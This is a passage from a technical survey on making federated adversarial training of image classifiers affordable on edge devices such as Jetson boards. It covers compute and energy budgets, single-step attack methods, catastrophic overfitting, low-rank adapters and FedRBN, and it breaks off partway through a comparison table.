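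Even a board meant for machine learning can run out of memory. The Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer with a graphics processor, has 7.31 GiB of memory available for its processors to share. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) reports that methods using backpropagation with ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, could fit batches of at most 16 images on this board.

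### Swapping, or a smaller network

If the network does not fit in memory, the device can swap data to and from storage. Tang and colleagues found that, on a device with only 20% of the memory needed for training, swapping could take longer than the computation. They attribute this to slow storage and the overhead of the software that manages the transfers.

As a rough estimate, Tang and colleagues' operation counts for VGG16 imply that a Jetson TX2, an older board in their set of devices, takes under 0.1 seconds per pass over a batch at peak speed. The missing 80% of the memory is about 242 MB. Reading that much data takes 0.16 seconds at the TX2's 1.5 GB/s, and some of it also has to be written back. PGD-10 needs 11 passes for each update, so if each pass moves that much data, reading alone takes about 1.8 seconds per batch. Tang and colleagues emulated their devices from specifications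 like these, so real boards could be slower or faster.

A smaller network avoids swapping but loses accuracy. Tang and colleagues trained a small and a large network on each of two datasets, with 100 clients and label skew, and tested them against PGD-20 with perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Dataset | Network | Memory | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small, 3 convolutional layers | 1× | 66.57% | 54.33% |
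| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 5× | 79.74% | 56.76% |
| Caltech-256 | small, 4 convolutional layers | 1× | 25.64% | 13.49% |
| Caltech-256 | ResNet34 | 5× | 46.56% | 19.76% |

On CIFAR-10, the small network loses 13 points of clean accuracy but only 2.4 points of robust accuracy. Someone who cares mainly about robustness on a simple task might accept that. On Caltech-256, which has 256 classes of photographs, clean and robust accuracy both fall by about a third or more, so the small network is much less attractive for harder tasks.

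These numbers are useful for comparing networks within the study. They do not combine well with other results, because the robust accuracies are far above the 36% that Shah and colleagues measured for VGG-9 on skewed CIFAR-10.

### Time and energy on small boards

Good timings of FGSM or PGD training on phones and small boards are hard to find. Singh and colleagues give figures for a Raspberry Pi, but the figures do not add up, and it is unclear which attack the clients used. *DART* (Bekdache and Shanbhag, 2025) provides the closest detailed measurements, taken while training ResNet-18 on a Jetson Orin Nano with batches of 64 small images.

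The measurements are of training for corruption robustness, which means accuracy under noise, blur or weather effects. The three robust methods in the table train on randomly transformed images and use no attack, so their costs are not those of PGD. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the network's basic arithmetic. The last column is the measured energy divided by the time.

| Method | FLOPs | Memory | Time per batch | Energy per batch | Average power |
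|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (clean) | 1× | 1× | 0.39 s | 1.43 J | 3.7 W |
| FedProx (clean) | 1× | 1.3× | 0.41 s | 1.53 J | 3.7 W |
| FedAFA | 2× | 1.7× | 0.75 s (1.94×) | 2.76 J (1.93×) | 3.7 W |
| FedAugMix | 3× | 2.57× | 1.02 s (2.64×) | 4.15 J (2.90×) | 4.1 W |
| FedPrime | 3× | 2.57× | 8.28 s (21.46×) | 8.20 J (5.73×) | 1.0 W |

FedAugMix and FedPrime need the same number of FLOPs, but FedPrime takes eight times as long. The board draws about a quarter as much power during FedPrime as during FedAugMix, which suggests that the graphics processor spends most of its time waiting for transformed images. The FLOP count includes the network's computation but not the work of transforming the images.

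PGD needs little preparation of this kind, because it changes the images after each pass using only the sign of the gradient and a clipping step. Its running time should therefore depend more closely on the number of passes, and a factor of 21 would be a poor estimate for it. The figures in the memory column do not apply to PGD either. FedAugMix has to keep the activations of three versions of each image for one update, whereas PGD runs its passes one after another and reuses the memory. Bekdache and Shanbhag point out that training for fewer epochs does not reduce the memory overhead, so it would not help any method that exceeds the device's memory.

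Several other things separate FLOPs from time:

- **The processor.** On a Jetson Nano, the graphics processor trained ResNet-18 about ten times as fast as the main processor at nearly the same power, according to *Accelerated Training on Low-Power Edge Devices* (2025). The same FLOPs therefore took about ten times the energy on the main processor.
- **Storage and data loading.** A processor stalls when the next batch is late. S.K, Kesanapalli and Simmhan (2022), in *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices for Training Deep Learning Models*, treat storage type and loading method as settings to tune, along with batch size.
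- **The power mode.** Jetson boards let the user limit clock speeds and active cores. *Federated Learning within Global Energy Budget over Heterogeneous Edge Accelerators* (2025) draws on timings of 4,368 power modes on a single type of board to find the fastest mode for a given amount of energy.
- **The model of board.** In *Where is the Testbed for my Federated Learning Research?* (2024), the Jetson Xavier NX was slower per batch than the older Jetson Nano, despite better specifications.

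### Waiting for the slowest client

In a synchronous round, the server averages the models only after the last client has finished. The length of the round is therefore set by the slowest client:

$$T_{\text{round}}=\max_k\big(T_k^{\text{download}}+T_k^{\text{training}}+T_k^{\text{upload}}\big)$$

Suppose nine clients need 10 seconds for clean local training and a tenth client needs 50. The nine wait 40 seconds for the tenth. If adversarial training makes every client 8 times slower, the nine finish after 80 seconds and wait another 320. If the slow client also has to swap memory, the wait grows. Such differences are realistic, since the devices Tang and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 range from 0.1 to 3.7 trillion operations per second at peak.

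A device also uses energy while it waits for slower devices. *RELIEF* (2026) describes a test with two Jetson Orin boards, one limited to 60 watts and the other to 15, in which the faster board waits for the slower one in every round. The paper reports idle time separately from computation and communication, and integrates power over the whole round, which includes energy that a measurement would miss if it stopped when local training ended.

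A server can set a deadline and leave out late clients. This shortens the round but excludes the data on slow devices. The shared model will be less accurate and less robust for owners of cheap phones if they photograph different things from owners of expensive ones.

### Working out a budget

Measuring convergence takes hundreds of rounds, but measuring the time and energy of a training step takes only minutes, so it makes sense to study convergence on a server with simulated clients and measure steps on the real device. Bekdache and Shanbhag trained on data-centre graphics cards and used the Jetson's time and energy per batch to estimate the totals for clients.

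1. Run the full adversarial training step on the weakest device that has to take part, and record the peak memory of the whole process. If it does not fit, reduce the batch or change the network before measuring anything else.
2. Time a few hundred clean and adversarial steps in the power mode the clients will use, loading data from their actual storage. Record the energy over the same period.
3. Simulate clean and adversarial training with realistic label skew. Note the round at which clean accuracy levels off in the clean run, and the round at which robust accuracy peaks in the adversarial run.
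4. Multiply the steps per round by the time and energy per step, then by the number of rounds each client will join. Add the uploads and any waiting.
5. Check that the longest single round fits into the time for which a device is usually available.

In this example, a Jetson Orin Nano trains ResNet-18 on 640 images in batches of 64 for five local epochs, or 50 updates, per round. We assume that it joins 30 rounds of clean training or 80 rounds with PGD-7, the same ratio as Shah and colleagues' 300 and 800, and that every pass takes as long as a clean step.

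| | Clean training | PGD-7 training |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1,500 | 32,000 |
| Training time per round | 20 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
| Total training time | 10 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Energy | 2.1 kJ | 45.8 kJ |
| Upload (11.2 million weights) | 1.3 GB | 3.6 GB |

The PGD-7 column is an estimate, because nobody timed PGD for this table. If each attack step added only 0.49 of the time of a clean step, as Johnson and Rim measured on a desktop card, the total time would fall to 1.9 hours. The upload would stay at 3.6 GB, since it depends only on the size of the network and the number of rounds.

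## Making adversarial training cheaper on the device

### Fewer attack steps and fewer adversarial images

The first way to try to reduce computation is to run fewer PGD steps, because this means changing only one setting. With $s$ steps, each batch takes $1+s$ passes, so going from PGD-10 to PGD-3 cuts the computation from 11 passes to 4. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on accuracy with 15 federated clients fine-tuning ViT-B, a pretrained vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. The paper labels the setting "PGD strength", which presumably means the number of steps.

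| Attack steps in training | Passes per batch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 61.54% | 50.66% |
| 5 | 7 | 61.83% | 54.59% |
| 10 | 12 | 60.83% | 57.52% |
| 15 | 17 | 57.37% | 59.12% |

The pass counts are $s+2$ because Lorica's loss also uses the model's outputs on the unmodified images. Going from ten steps to five cuts the number of passes by 42% and lowers robust accuracy by 2.9 points. Going from five to three removes only two more passes and lowers robust accuracy by another 3.9 points, so five steps is a reasonable first choice for this model.

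A client can also attack only a fraction $r$ of each batch, which takes $1+rs$ passes for an $s$-step attack. Zizzo and colleagues used $r=0.5$ in *FAT* (2020), which would take 6 passes with PGD-10 instead of 11. Singh and colleagues used $r=0.3$ in their industrial system, which would take 3.1 passes with PGD-7 instead of 8. The effect of a smaller fraction on robustness is less clear, because few experiments vary only $r$.

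### FGSM with a random start

An attack needs at least one step, but plain FGSM training can fail completely against PGD. *Fast is better than free* showed in 2020 that a small change makes it work. The client starts from a random point within the limit and takes a slightly longer step:

$$\delta_0\sim\mathcal U[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d,\qquad \delta=\operatorname{clip}\big(\delta_0+1.25\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\ell(w;x+\delta_0,y),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

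This takes 2 passes per batch, the same as plain FGSM. The results below are for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, tested with PGD-50 from ten random starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
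| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free" training, 8 replays | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The paper describes random-start FGSM and PGD training as equally effective, although PGD-7 is 4.6 points more robust in this comparison. FGSM may still be a good trade-off for a weak device. The bigger worry is that it works with a step size of 10/255 but leaves the model with no robustness at 16/255.

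### Reusing one backward run

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes the attack gradient and the weight gradient in the same backward pass. One pass gives only a weak attack, so the method replays each batch $m$ times and keeps the perturbation from one replay to the next.

```
FREE STEP (d carries over from the previous batch)
  repeat m times:
    loss = L(w, x + d, y)                 # one forward run
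    g, h = gradients of loss in d and w   # one backward run
    d    = clip(d + eps * sign(g), -eps, eps)
    w    = w - eta * h
```

Each replay takes 1 pass, so dividing the number of epochs by $m$ brings the total down to that of clean training, which is why the method is called "free". However, free training needs many more passes than FGSM to become robust. In *Fast is better than free*, free training took 80 passes (the equivalent of 80 epochs at 1 pass per batch) and 17.4 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy. Random-start FGSM took 30 passes (15 epochs at 2 passes per batch) and 6.3 minutes, and PGD-7 took 80 passes (10 epochs at 8 passes per batch) and 17.5 minutes.

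These timings also support the earlier pass count. An epoch took 13.1 seconds with free training, 25.4 with FGSM and 104.9 with PGD-7, a ratio of 1 to 1.9 to 8.0. Johnson and Rim's lower ratio came from a small network.

Under label skew, free training could also push the clients' models further apart in each round. In the eight passes that PGD-7 needs for one weight update, free training makes eight updates, all on the same few images.

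### Attacking through the first layer

YOPO, short for "you only propagate once", is a 2019 method by Zhang and colleagues. It keeps many attack steps but makes most of them cheap, by leaving out what *Fast is better than free* describes as redundant calculations. The input affects the loss only through the output $z$ of the first layer, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\ell = J_1(x)^{\top}p,\qquad p=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}$$

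where $J_1$ is the first layer's matrix of derivatives. Computing $p$ takes a full pass through the network. YOPO then holds $p$ fixed for $n$ attack steps, each of which recomputes only the first layer. It repeats this $m$ times and takes the weight gradients from the same $m$ full passes. If the first layer accounts for a share $\varphi$ of the computation, the cost is roughly

$$m(1+n\varphi)\ \text{passes}$$

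With $m=5$, $n=3$ and $\varphi=0.02$, fifteen attack steps take about 5.3 passes, compared with 16 for PGD-15. In a shallow network with $\varphi=0.3$, they take 9.5 passes. The approximation gets worse as $n$ grows, because $p$ is held fixed when it should change with the image.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the FGSM results come from catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the one-step attack used in training but loses its resistance to PGD. Pan (2026) tracked this in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* by saving the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 25 to 100 batches.

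1. At first, FGSM and PGD change an image in similar directions, and the model correctly classifies about 45% of PGD-10 examples.
2. Over 200 to 300 batches, the two directions diverge. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, falls from 0.79 to 0.32.
3. Accuracy under PGD-10 then collapses within about 75 batches. In one run it went from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Clean accuracy rises, in another measurement from 73% to 80%.
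4. FGSM examples no longer fool the model, so the client is effectively training on clean images and has no reason to recover.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, suggest why a model can resist a large step but fail against a smaller one. FGSM always moves the image by about the same distance, so the model can learn the right answer at that distance without learning it at shorter distances. One of their models, trained at 8/255, did well when they moved images by 6/255 in the FGSM direction but badly at 2/255. PGD takes small steps, so it can find the distances where the model fails. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the effect to a backdoor, with the FGSM pattern as a trigger that the model learns to recognise.

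Training does not correct the collapse in robustness because the training loss hardly changes. Pan measured the model along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69 to 77% of its starting value. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same collapse with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool, so the problem is not limited to FGSM.

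### Detecting it during training

A client cannot detect the collapse from its training loss or its accuracy under FGSM. A short PGD attack doesn't reveal it either. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse. A check for collapse should use PGD with at least 10 steps on images held out from training.

Attacking a held-out batch with PGD-10 adds little computation if the client does it rarely. A client with 500 images in batches of 50 needs 20 forward-backward passes for an epoch of FGSM training. Attacking one held-out batch takes about 10 more, which increases computation by about 50% if done every epoch, but only about 10% if done once in a five-epoch round.

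A check on 50 images will catch a full collapse but not a small dip, because the standard error is about 7 points when accuracy is near 45%. The check needs to detect small dips if the system is meant to recover. In Pan's runs, healthy models never fell more than 6.5 points below their best PGD-10 accuracy, and the first abnormal epoch was always at least 9.6 points below it. Pan restores the averaged weights when the drop exceeds 8 points, which in one run gave a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points in the same run, the weights were restored one epoch later and the final accuracy was 7.9%. Ten clients could pool their counts of correct predictions to reduce the standard error to about 2 points without revealing any images.

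Teymourian and colleagues' PertAlign needs no separate attack. It is the cosine similarity between two input gradients, one from the FGSM step and one from the backward run that updates the weights:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(w;x+\delta_0,y),\ \nabla_x\ell(w;x+\delta,y)\big)$$

PertAlign uses two gradients. The client already computes the first, and it gets the second by extending the weight update's backward pass through one more layer to the image. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. PertAlign is the most practical warning for a weak client because it needs little extra computation and falls early.

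Stopping training when the warning appears preserves only part of the model's accuracy. In *Fast is better than free*, the plain FGSM model with early stopping had 71% clean and 39% robust accuracy, both lower than those of a model trained with a random start.

### Preventing it, and the added cost

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) provides the most useful current comparison, covering more than twenty methods trained for 100 epochs under the same conditions. The robust accuracies below are under AutoAttack at 8/255. Time is relative to random-start FGSM, and clean accuracy, time and memory are for CIFAR-10.

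| Method | Main change | Clean | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-100 | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | | 77.7% | 43.1% | 21.4% | 1.00× | 1.39 GB |
| N-FGSM | wider random noise | 78.6% | 47.8% | 24.9% | 1.02× | 1.39 GB |
| Free training | shared backward run | 75.2% | 44.3% | 21.8% | 1.04× | 1.40 GB |
| LIET | removes label information | 80.7% | 50.0% | 26.6% | 1.37× | 1.40 GB |
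| FGSM-PGI | starts from earlier attack gradients | 79.7% | 49.9% | 26.3% | 1.39× | 2.54 GB |
| NuAT | penalises inconsistent outputs | 81.0% | 50.1% | 14.4% | 1.54× | 1.90 GB |
| GradAlign | penalises misaligned input gradients | 79.4% | 48.0% | 25.4% | 2.95× | 2.01 GB |
| PGD, averaged weights | several attack steps | 82.4% | 50.5% | 26.9% | 3.69× | 1.39 GB |

N-FGSM is the obvious replacement for the 2020 recipe, since it gains 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and takes only 2% more time and no extra memory. LIET gains another 2 points, which brings it within half a point of PGD, but takes about a third more time. GradAlign, an early regulariser against catastrophic overfitting, takes most of the time that PGD does and is less robust. NuAT does very badly on CIFAR-100, which shows the risk of choosing a method by its CIFAR-10 score.

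A random start makes catastrophic overfitting less likely but does not rule it out over a long training run. Random-start FGSM varied by 5.3 points between runs on CIFAR-10, probably because at least one run collapsed early.

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or beat PGD training, but this depends on which PGD result is used for comparison. Their basic PGD method reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the version with averaged weights reached 50.5%. Keeping a running average requires storing one extra copy of the weights but no extra passes through the network, so a client or server with room for the copy should probably try averaging before adding more attack steps.

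Newer methods do about as well. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.6% on CIFAR-10 with 1.42 times the compute of plain FGSM training. Its method uses a different attack step and penalizes changes in the model's output. When the method used the ordinary FGSM step instead, one of three runs collapsed.

Pan's own method penalises differences between the outputs on clean and adversarial images, and resets the weights as described above. It reached 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and 27.2% on CIFAR-100 in about half the time PGD takes. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, though Pan notes that seeing no collapses in four runs is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. Resetting did not fix plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually lose their robustness too.

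SORA changes the size of the attack step as training goes on. Let $g$ be the gradient used for the attack, $g'$ the gradient at the resulting adversarial example, and $v$ a running average of $\operatorname{sign}(g)^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1$. If the loss is exactly linear, the two gradients are equal and $v=1$. The largest step for the next batch is

$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

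or simply $2\varepsilon$ when $v\ge 1$. At a limit of 8/255, the largest step is 16/255 while the loss is nearly linear and falls to about 10/255 when $v=0.5$. Each colour value gets a random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$, so the model cannot rely on a fixed distance. SORA needs almost no computation beyond the 2 passes of FGSM, because it uses the previous batches' gradients.

### Small and skewed client datasets

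No published study appears to have measured catastrophic overfitting in federated clients. The closest evidence is from Teymourian and colleagues, who trained centrally on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with unequal class sizes. Using one fixed set of hyperparameters for each method, they measured the following accuracies at 8/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
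| Plain FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| AAER, a regulariser | 81.43% | 1.89% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% |

N-FGSM works well on CIFAR-10 but loses nearly all its robustness on PathMNIST. Class imbalance may not be the cause, since PathMNIST also has finer textures and classes that are harder to tell apart. Whatever the cause, such failures are a risk for federated systems, where nobody can inspect the clients' data before choosing a method. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that did well on both datasets.

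Label skew also reduces robustness without catastrophic overfitting. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) used PGD examples in federated training. When each client had only two classes, clean accuracy fell from 66% to 27% and robust accuracy from 52% to about 25%. Tracking both accuracies helps distinguish the two problems, because in catastrophic overfitting clean accuracy stays steady or rises while accuracy under PGD collapses.

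Federated averaging might offer some protection. Every round replaces each client's weights with an average, much like Pan's reset, and this could cancel some of the drift if the clients drift in unrelated directions. But Pan attributes the reset's failure in plain FGSM training to drift in a consistent direction, and averaging will not remove the drift if all the clients share that direction.

The amount of data per client could also matter. The client with 500 images makes 50 updates in a round of five epochs, fewer than the 75 or so in Pan's collapse. On a client with several thousand images, the whole collapse could happen between two uploads. Until someone tests this, it is safer to log PertAlign on each client and run an occasional PGD-10 check on the shared model.

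### Federated systems with cheap attacks

*SAFE*, the FGSM-based system for brain-computer interfaces from January 2026, gives each client one person's brain recordings and tests the model on a person who took no part in training. The table covers two of its five datasets: a six-class task in which people imagine movements, and a two-class task based on responses to events. Accuracy is the average over classes, and white-box accuracy is an average over FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack.

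| Training | Passes | Six classes: clean | Six classes: white-box | Two classes: clean | Two classes: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 1 | 35.5% | 10.3% | 77.2% | 67.0% |
| FGSM | 2 | 26.1% | 20.3% | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| FGSM, local normalisation | 2 | 40.7% | 25.0% | 80.4% | 73.8% |
| Full SAFE, with perturbed weights | 3 | 41.9% | 27.8% | 81.6% | 75.1% |

FGSM alone doubles white-box accuracy on the six-class task but lowers clean accuracy by 9 points. Local normalisation, in which each client keeps its own normalisation layers during training, more than recovers the lost accuracy without adding a pass. The weight perturbation adds a third pass and improves accuracy against white-box attacks by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, so it is the first part to drop on a very weak device.

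The averages don't show the results for individual attacks, but they make a complete collapse in accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack unlikely. If accuracy under both had been zero on the six-class task, the 27.8% average would have required 83% accuracy under FGSM, which is twice the clean accuracy. The study reports the savings only as pass counts, without timings on client hardware.

Singh and colleagues' intrusion detector, from December 2025, is a small network of about 487,000 weights. With changes to the rescaled network-traffic features limited to 0.1, the full system had 89.3% accuracy under FGSM and 84.7% under PGD-20. A model trained with ordinary federated averaging still had 63.9% under PGD-20, whereas undefended image models usually fall to about zero. The attack is therefore much easier to resist than those on CIFAR-10, and the high score is weak evidence that an adversarial fraction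 of 30% is enough for images.

The same paper also describes a variant that makes adversarial examples only from inputs the model classifies with high confidence. This reportedly cuts the system's total overhead from 97% to 43% and lowers robustness by 2.1%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's timings, because such a cut would save about 7.7 seconds per round, more than the 6.9 seconds attributed to all adversarial training. Choosing which inputs to attack may well be useful, but these figures are weak evidence for how much overhead it saves.

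### Low-rank adapters

If the clients start from a large pretrained model, they can leave most of its weights alone and train a small addition. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W=W_0+AB$$

where $A$ has only a few columns and $B$ equally few rows. The client freezes $W_0$ and trains $A$ and $B$. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, $W_0$ has 589,824 weights, and with rank 4, $A$ and $B$ have 3,072 each. A variant called LoRA-FA also freezes $A$, so the client trains and uploads only $B$.

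Lorica uses LoRA-FA for federated adversarial training. Its predecessor, Sylva, which the same group presented in 2025, used ordinary LoRA. In each round, a Lorica client generates PGD examples against the complete model, then trains its adapters and its final classification layer. It uploads the adapters but keeps the classification layer, which adapts to the client's own mix of classes. After the last round, each client fine-tunes a few selected layers on clean data to recover some clean accuracy.

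With adapters, the attack still has to run through the whole network, including the frozen weights. If a forward pass takes $F$ compute, adapters reduce the final training pass from about $3F$ to $2F$ by removing most of the weight gradients, but each attack step still takes $2F$. For PGD-10, the total falls from $23F$ to $22F$, a 4% saving. The extra clean pass in Lorica's loss raises this to 8%. The saving reaches a third only if the original program needlessly computed weight gradients during the attack.

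Qi and colleagues measured larger savings on a Jetson AGX Orin, a board used in self-driving cars. The table compares full federated adversarial training with Lorica.

| Model | Memory | Time per epoch | Upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 1.04 → 0.63 GB | 990 → 770 s | 1.2 → 0.8 s |
| ViT-B | 4.86 → 2.73 GB | 1,130 → 800 s | 13.8 → 0.7 s |
| ViT-L | 11.43 → 5.37 GB | 2,410 → 1,380 s | 48.2 → 0.9 s |

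Training time fell by 22 to 43%. The original program may have computed weight gradients it didn't need, which would explain part of the reduction. Another part may come from lower memory use, since the client no longer stores or updates gradients for hundreds of millions of weights. At 800 seconds per epoch, a round of five epochs with ViT-B still takes 67 minutes.

The test used a fast local network, so the smaller upload would save more time on a phone than the measured times show. The trainable part of ViT-B shrinks from 84.8 million weights to about 1 million. At 4 bytes per weight and 1 MB/s, uploading these weights would take about 4 seconds instead of nearly 6 minutes.

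On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, Lorica reached 60.8% accuracy on clean images and 57.5% under PGD attack. Qi and colleagues report gains of up to 55.0% in clean accuracy and 35.3% in robustness over a weak baseline, federated averaging with PGD training, which had 39.3% accuracy on clean images and 42.5% on attacked ones. An attack should not make a model more accurate, so either the baseline or the test has a problem. Sylva is a better comparison, with 59.0% clean and 55.0% robust accuracy.

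The effect of adapters on robustness also depends on the type of model. In a separate test without federated clients, LoRA-FA raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B from 59.0% to 62.1%, but lowered that of ResNet18, a much smaller convolutional network, from 54.4% to 46.7%. Using adapters on a phone that can only hold a small convolutional network would therefore save memory and upload time but make the model considerably less robust.

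## Dividing adversarial training unevenly among clients

Fewer attack steps and low-rank adapters reduce every client's work by roughly the same proportion. But devices in one federated system can differ more than thirtyfold in speed, so another option is to give most of the adversarial training to the clients fast enough to do it.

### Adversarial training on strong clients only

The simplest plan is to have the strong clients train adversarially and the weak ones train on clean data, with the server averaging all the models as usual. *FADE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. There were 100 clients, 20 of which trained with PGD-10, and the server picked 30 clients in each round. 80% of each client's images came from two classes.

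| Dataset and network | Clients training adversarially | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 7 layers | all | 78.39% | 66.93% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 7 layers | 20% | 83.83% | 48.61% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | all | 64.73% | 33.27% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 20% | 74.77% | 19.22% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rises by 10 points, but the model loses more than two fifths of its robust accuracy. The plan cuts a weak client's computation from 11 passes per batch to 1, which lowers the average over all clients to $0.2\times 11+0.8\times 1=3$. It saves no memory, because every client still trains the whole network.

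The loss of robustness is not surprising. If all clients hold the same amount of data, the system as a whole minimises

$$0.2\,L_{\text{adversarial}}+0.8\,L_{\text{clean}}$$

Four fifths of each average comes from clients that do no adversarial training, so their updates can undo the robustness gained by the strong clients. The adversarial training also covers only a fifth of the data.

The result is even worse when each client keeps its own normalisation layers instead of sharing them. Robust accuracy, averaged over all clients, then fell from 57.28% to 16.51% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.92% to 16.02% on Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the average would be 16.6% if the strong clients kept all their robustness and the weak ones had none, so almost no robustness seems to have reached the weak clients.

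### FedRBN: sharing normalisation statistics

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Robustness Propagation*, proposed a way to pass robustness to the weak clients through those normalisation layers. Their method is called FedRBN. Batch normalisation rescales the values in each channel of a layer:

$$\mathrm{BN}(x)=a\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon_0}}+b$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, which the network estimates from the data during training and stores for later use. The network learns $a$ and $b$ by gradient descent, and $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

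In FedRBN, each client keeps its own mean and variance because images from different sources produce different values inside the network. Adversarial examples also shift these values, even when the images look unchanged, so each client has one set of statistics for clean inputs and another for adversarial inputs. A strong client measures both sets during training, but a weak client can't measure the adversarial set because it makes no adversarial examples.

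The server fills the gap with a weighted average over the set $S$ of strong clients. For a weak client $k$, the estimates are

$$\hat\mu_{a,k}=\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_{j}\,\mu_{a,j},\qquad \hat\sigma^2_{a,k}=\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_{j}\,\sigma^2_{a,j},\qquad \alpha_{j}=\frac{e^{q_{j}/0.01}}{\sum_{i\in S}e^{q_{i}/0.01}}$$

The similarity $q_j$ compares the clean statistics of clients $j$ and $k$, using the cosine similarity of their means and of their variances, averaged over the layers. The published formula also divides by the number of strong clients, which would make the estimates too small because the weights already add up to 1. Small differences in similarity change the weights a lot. If two strong clients have similarities of 0.95 and 0.93, the first gets 88% of the weight.

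A weak client then trains on its clean images with both sets of statistics:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{clean statistics}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{estimated adversarial statistics}}$$

The second loss keeps the estimated statistics fixed and trains the other weights to work with them, with $\lambda=0.5$ by default. Weak clients therefore make 2 passes per batch and run no attack. Strong clients use PGD-7 and also train on the clean images, which takes 9 passes. If 20% of clients are strong, the average is 3.4 passes, or 38% of the computation needed if every client were strong. Hong and colleagues counted operations and got 39% on their digit images. In their summary they give a figure of less than 33%, which fits only the version without the second loss. The extra upload is negligible because one set of statistics for the digit network is 5,632 numbers, compared with about 14 million weights.

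Hong and colleagues divided digit images from five sources among 50 clients. When 20% of the clients were strong, robust accuracy was 41.9% if the weak clients used only clean statistics. It rose to 51.0% with the estimated adversarial statistics and to 55.8% when the second loss was added. On DomainNet, a set of photographs, paintings and drawings, the estimated statistics alone lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 22.1% to 21.4%, but adding the second loss raised it to 28.1%. So copying statistics is not enough when the clients' images differ a lot. Training on DomainNet with $\lambda=0.5$ failed to converge until they limited the length of the second loss's gradient to 10.

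The 2021 version of the paper also compares FedRBN with "free" adversarial training on every client, at about the same total computation. FedRBN reached 86.2% clean and 56.1% robust accuracy, compared with 63.6% and 47.1% for free training. In this comparison, running a full attack on a few clients worked better than running a lighter one on all of them. Newer single-step methods such as N-FGSM would be a stronger baseline than free training.

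#### The conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the clients' uploads without access to any individual upload. It is meant to stop the server from inferring private data from one client's update. FedRBN's server needs each client's clean statistics to compare them, and each strong client's adversarial statistics to weight them. A system could therefore use secure aggregation for the model weights, but not for these statistics.

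Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics might leak private information and suggest that clients add random noise to them. The server still sees each upload, but the noise limits what it can infer from it.

Giving all strong clients equal weight may be a simpler solution, since the server then needs only sums. In the tests with 20% strong clients, equal weights lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points on the digits and 0.6 on DomainNet. The drop was 7 points when all the strong clients held digits from a single source, so this works best when the strong clients' data are varied.

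#### Why three tests of FedRBN disagree

The FADE and FedProphet experiments both included FedRBN as a baseline, with very different results. Each row below compares FedRBN with adversarial training of the whole network on every client. Accuracies are listed as clean / robust, with robust accuracy measured under PGD.

| Test | Dataset | Strong clients | FedRBN | All clients adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
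| Hong and colleagues | Digits | 20% | 87.3% / 55.8% | 84.9% / 62.0% |
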